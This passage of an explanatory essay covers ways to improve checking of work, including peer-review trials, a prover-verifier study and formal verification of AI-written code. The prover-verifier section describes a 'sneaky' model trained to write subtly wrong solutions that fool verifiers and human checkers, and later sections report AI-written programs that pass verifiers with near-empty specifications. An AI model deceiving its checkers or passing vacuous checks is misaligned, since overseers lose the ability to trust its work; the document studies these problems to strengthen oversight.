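The same review covered 22 trials of ways to improve peer review, and most of the effects were small or uncertain. The table gives four of these effects in standard deviations.

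| Change | What the researchers scored | Effect (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a statistical reviewer | The final paper | 0.58 (0.19 to 0.98) |
| Using a checklist | The final paper | 0.19 (−0.22 to 0.61) |
| Revealing reviewers' names | The review | 0.14 (0.05 to 0.24) |
| Hiding authors' names | The review | 0.12 (−0.12 to 0.36) |

Reviewers who knew that others would see their names wrote slightly better reviews but were less likely to recommend rejection. That trade-off might be fine for a journal, but it is worrying when the verdicts are used as training data.

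The result for checklists is disappointing, because omissions are hard to notice unaided but easy to find with a list. But the range of plausible effects includes a worthwhile benefit. The trials also measured the final paper, so a gap that a reviewer spotted with the list wouldn't have counted if the authors didn't fill it. It is too early to give up on checklists, particularly for AI output, where a supervisor can send the work back until every item is there.

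General training has the worst record. A day's training gave the *BMJ* reviewers only a small, temporary benefit. Houry and colleagues suspected that such training was too brief and general, so they tried mentoring. They paired new reviewers at *Annals of Emergency Medicine* with volunteers from the top 5 percent of the journal's reviewers. For each of the newcomer's first three reviews, both reviewed the same paper and were supposed to discuss it.

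The mentoring didn't help. Editors gave the 24 mentored reviewers an average of 3.5 out of 5, and the 22 others 3.4. The pairs had been in touch only 2.6 times on average, so the mentoring wasn't intensive. Houry and colleagues think that real improvement would need prompt, detailed feedback and a quick chance to try again, which few journals have the resources to provide. Planted errors could provide some of that with little extra work, since a program can show reviewers which errors they missed as soon as they submit a review.

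None of the 22 trials tested giving reviewers more time. The experiments on attention suggest that extra time helps people who stopped too early much more than people who don't know what to look for. A supervisor with an extra hour for review should probably give it to a second reader with a different list of questions.

### Training models to write work that people can check

The other way to improve checking is to change the work being checked. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, 2024).

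They began by training a model only to get the right answers. The model became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways, and eventually turned into near-gibberish that still ended in the right number. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as training went on.

The researchers then set up a game between two models. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. A larger model, the prover, is rewarded for solutions that the verifier rates as convincing. These must be correct when the prover is in its helpful role and wrong when it is in its sneaky role. After each round, the researchers train a new verifier on a mixture that includes the latest solutions from both roles, then repeat the game.

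The sneaky prover in effect plants errors automatically. The verifier has to learn to catch them, and the helpful prover has to write so that a verifier trained this way can recognise correct work.

Over several rounds, the helpful solutions became more accurate, and the contractors judged them faster and more reliably. By the end, the solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and were correct much more often. The model trained only for correct answers was still right more often, a gap the researchers call a "legibility tax".

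Meanwhile, the sneaky solutions became subtler. Early ones had several obvious mistakes, while later ones might have only one, such as a sentence translated into the wrong equation. The contractors got worse at spotting these mistakes, though Kirchner and colleagues warn that this test had design flaws. They suggest using the sneaky model to produce faulty work for training AI critics. The model could also supply new errors for testing people, since a model's mistakes change during training and an old set of planted errors may no longer resemble them.

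The results depended heavily on the verifier's size relative to the prover. Training worked well when the verifier had a thousandth of the prover's computing power, but became unstable at a ten-thousandth. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it didn't become harder to fool, and the prover's solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it. If so, developers shouldn't use a model to check one that closely resembles it.

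Another version of the reward, which gave correctness strict priority over persuasiveness, worked worse. The researchers think the two roles drifted into different styles, so that the verifier could tell them apart without checking any mathematics. Similarly, if planted sentences read differently from the rest, checkers will learn to spot them by their style.

This kind of training needs problems with known answers, like those in school mathematics, and much of the work that most needs checking doesn't have them. Reviewers also had only forty-five seconds, so the results may apply more to skimming than to careful review. Still, training only for right answers made the solutions harder to check, so developers who want people to be able to check a model's work probably have to train for that directly.

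### Checks that don't depend on attention

A formal proof lets a machine do the checking. It requires a specification, which states precisely what a program must do, and a proof that the program meets it. A small program called a proof checker then checks every step. Unlike a human reviewer, the checker isn't affected by fatigue or by an expectation that the proof is right. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this suits language models well, because it doesn't matter if they invent nonsense when the checker will reject it. He would rather have AI prove its code correct than have people review it.

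Until recently, formally verifying software took far too much work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, which took 20 person-years to verify. Anthropic and its partner Theorem had Claude write proofs for 123 widely used open-source libraries, and in the process Claude found bugs that people had overlooked for years.

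Proofs can also reveal mistakes in work that experts have written with care. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how the company Succinct used Claude to formalise one of its own papers. The checker exposed an error in 30 pages of dense mathematics, where one protocol had a slightly weaker privacy guarantee than the company had claimed. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* reports that proofs caught several bugs that ordinary review by an AI model had missed.

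A proof covers only what its specification states. The Anthropic proofs show that certain test programs built from the libraries exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They apply to 239 entry points, to inputs under 64 megabytes, and to a model of one type of computer (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026)). The proofs are valuable because attackers often exploit memory errors, but an image library could meet the specification and still turn every picture upside down.

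Errors can also lie outside the part a proof covers. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* describes lean-zip, a file-compression program that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct. In 105 million test runs, its own code produced no memory errors. The tests did find two bugs outside the proofs, one of them in the runtime, the supporting software the program needs to run (jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026)).

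In the worst case, the proof establishes almost nothing the user cares about. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) followed another team's method to have Claude Opus 4.7 write 1,640 programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The verifier accepted 99.1 percent of them. But 94.7 percent of the accepted programs had no clause stating what the result should be, so the verifier had confirmed only basic properties, such as that the program would finish. 1.9 percent had a clause that referred to the separate specification.

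The other team isn't at fault for that, because its method never required such clauses. The problem arises when a reader takes a report of "99 percent verified" to mean "99 percent correct".

A program can be verified against its specification and still be wrong. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. A careless specification requires only that the result isn't negative, so the verifier accepts a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7. Their own system always ties the proof to a specification, yet on two sets of tasks, 11 to 15 percent of its verified programs failed hidden tests.

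So a person still has to judge whether the proof is about the right thing. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, say in *The proof is in the spec* that specification has become the bottleneck now that proofs are easy to produce. Succinct likewise found the underlying definitions harder to write than the proofs. Its staff reviewed the theorems by putting the English and formal versions side by side. This takes much less reading than checking the whole proof, but it still relies on human reviewers, who are worst at noticing omissions, such as a condition missing from a specification.

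Planted errors can also help find weak specifications. Vempaty and colleagues describe a test that turns a specification into a runnable check and feeds it outputs known to be wrong. If the check accepts one, the specification is too weak. In the list example, a single planted answer of 0 would expose the problem. But somebody has to think of the wrong answer first. A programmer who forgets that a refund can't exceed the original payment will probably leave that rule out of both the specification and the tests.
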